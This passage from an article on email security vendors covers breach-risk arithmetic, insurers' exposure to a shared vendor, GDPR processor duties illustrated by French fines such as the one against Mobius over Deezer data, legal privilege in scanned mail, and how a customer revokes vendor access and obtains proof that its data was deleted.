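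If wide access prevents only 65%, the extra saving falls to $20,000 and the break-even chance of a breach falls to 0.33% a year, or one breach in 300 years. Few customers could be confident that their vendor is that safe. Whether wide access is worth the risk therefore depends heavily on how much it improves detection, and the published evidence on that is poor.

The chance of a breach is even harder to estimate, because the Mimecast breach is the only public case of its kind and others may never have been disclosed. A customer will usually learn more by calculating its break-even point and asking whether the true chance could plausibly be higher. The customer can also reduce L. If short retention and tighter permissions cut the cost of a breach under wide access from $8 million to $4 million without affecting detection, the break-even point would rise from 1% to 3%.

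The formula gives an average, but a company can go bankrupt long before its losses average out. A company that couldn't survive an $8 million loss should accept somewhat more fraud to avoid such a loss.

### Why shared breaches worry insurers and regulators

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers with wide access, each with a 1% yearly chance of an $8 million loss. The insurer would pay $80 million a year on average. If every customer uses a different vendor and the breaches are unrelated, about ten customers will claim in a typical year, and the insurer can plan for that.

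If all 1,000 customers use the same vendor and a single breach exposes all of them, the average annual loss is still $80 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $8 billion in the remaining year. If the breach came early, premiums based on the average would fall far short of $8 billion. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask which detection services its customers use and to limit what it will pay for one event.

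Real breaches usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Mimecast's intruders, for example, apparently targeted only a few of the customers they could have reached.

Regulators' concern is that a breach at a shared vendor could affect hospitals, courts and suppliers at once, when investigators and replacement services are already overstretched. An individual customer has little reason to consider that harm. It also overlooks how each new customer makes the vendor a more valuable target, which may raise the risk for the others.

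### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, applies to most business email because the messages name or describe people. The organisation that uses a detection service is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is normally a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

The data minimisation rule in Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. It doesn't forbid wide access, but the customer needs a reason for each level. A company can justify access to internal mail if its trial showed that this helped to catch hijacked accounts. A company that granted Mail.ReadWrite but never switched on automatic removal has no reason to keep write access, and should reduce the permission to Mail.Read. Article 5 also limits how long the vendor can keep identifiable data, so the vendor needs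 a reason for storing clean messages.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the customer and the vendor to protect the data in proportion to the risk, so the customer can't pass the whole duty to the vendor. Dissent (2021), in *FR*, relays a French case in which the regulator fined a company €150,000 and the vendor processing its data €75,000 for inadequate defences against attacks using stolen passwords.

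Article 28 requires, among other things, a contract that binds the processor to the customer's instructions. The most instructive case for email vendors is the €1 million fine against Mobius Solutions, which the French regulator CNIL explains in *Data breach* (2025). Mobius ran advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer and used Deezer's data to improve its own product. It argued that better services were part of the contract. CNIL disagreed, because no clause allowed this use and Deezer hadn't asked for it.

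An email vendor that trains shared models on customers' messages could face the same objection if a customer's contract mentions only threat detection for that customer. A vendor outside the EU may not be protected, since Mobius had no office there. The customer should decide whether to allow such training, and have the contract specify which data the vendor may use and for which models.

### Mail between lawyers and clients

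Legal privilege lets clients keep certain confidential communications with their lawyers out of court proceedings, usually only if the communications stay confidential. Sending a message through a vendor that is bound to secrecy generally doesn't forfeit privilege, but the rules vary between countries. An opponent may argue that privilege was lost if the vendor's staff read the message or the vendor used it for training.

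Excluding lawyers' mailboxes from scanning protects only part of the company's legal correspondence. If an accounts clerk asks the company's lawyer about a disputed invoice, the answer is also in the clerk's mailbox, which the service probably scans. Lawyers who handle settlements or property sales are also attractive targets for payment fraud, so weaker protection for them could be expensive.

It may be better to scan privileged mail automatically and restrict what happens afterwards. The vendor could delete the text after reaching a verdict, exclude it from training, and bar its staff from opening it without the customer's approval. The customer could send its lawyers' phishing reports to its own security team first, so that nobody forwards a privileged thread to the vendor's reviewers by mistake. The contract should also require the vendor, where the law permits, to warn the customer of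 any court order or government demand for the mail, so that the customer can claim privilege before the vendor hands anything over.

### Leaving a vendor

The customer should have another filter working before it cuts off the old one. If the old service was an email gateway, the customer must also change its MX record and remove any rule that makes Microsoft or Google trust mail from the gateway's addresses. If the rule stays, mail from those addresses might bypass the new checks. The customer should also export the logs it needs and retrieve any genuine mail from quarantine, since it may lose both when the account closes.

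Ending the contract doesn't withdraw the vendor's permissions. In Microsoft 365, an administrator should delete the vendor's app from the tenant in Entra ID, which also removes the roles assigned to it in Exchange. Microsoft warns that changes to an app's permissions can take 30 minutes to two hours to apply. In Google Workspace, according to Google, deleting the app's domain-wide delegation immediately stops anything that depends on it, though a second administrator may have to approve the deletion. The customer should then check the access logs for several weeks and look for a second app, because vendors sometimes register separate apps for scanning email and removing it.

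Under the GDPR, a processor must delete or return personal data when the service ends, unless the law requires it to keep a copy, but proof of deletion is hard to get. Mobius kept the data of more than 46 million Deezer users after its contract ended in December 2020. It told the regulator that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge to a system outside its main service. PPC Land's *French regulator fines Israeli marketing platform €1M for processor violations* adds that Mobius claimed to have discovered the copy only after Deezer reported the breach, by which time the data had appeared on the dark web. Even an honestly signed certificate of deletion would not have proved that the data was gone.

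A useful deletion certificate gives a deletion date for each kind of data, including logs, embeddings, reported messages, test copies and backups, and covers the other companies the vendor used. It also records what happened to models trained on the customer's mail. The contract should let the customer ask for supporting records, such as the deletion logs and the date the last backup expired.

While the service is still running, the customer can also create an email address to help detect theft, and include it only in a few stored messages in a mailbox that the service scans. If a stranger later sends mail to that address, someone has probably obtained a copy of those messages. They may have been copied even if no mail arrives, because a thief may never use the address.

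A customer that ran the service in its own cloud account has much better evidence of deletion, since it can delete the storage and encryption keys itself. It still has to ask about any messages its staff reported to the vendor, because those copies left the account.
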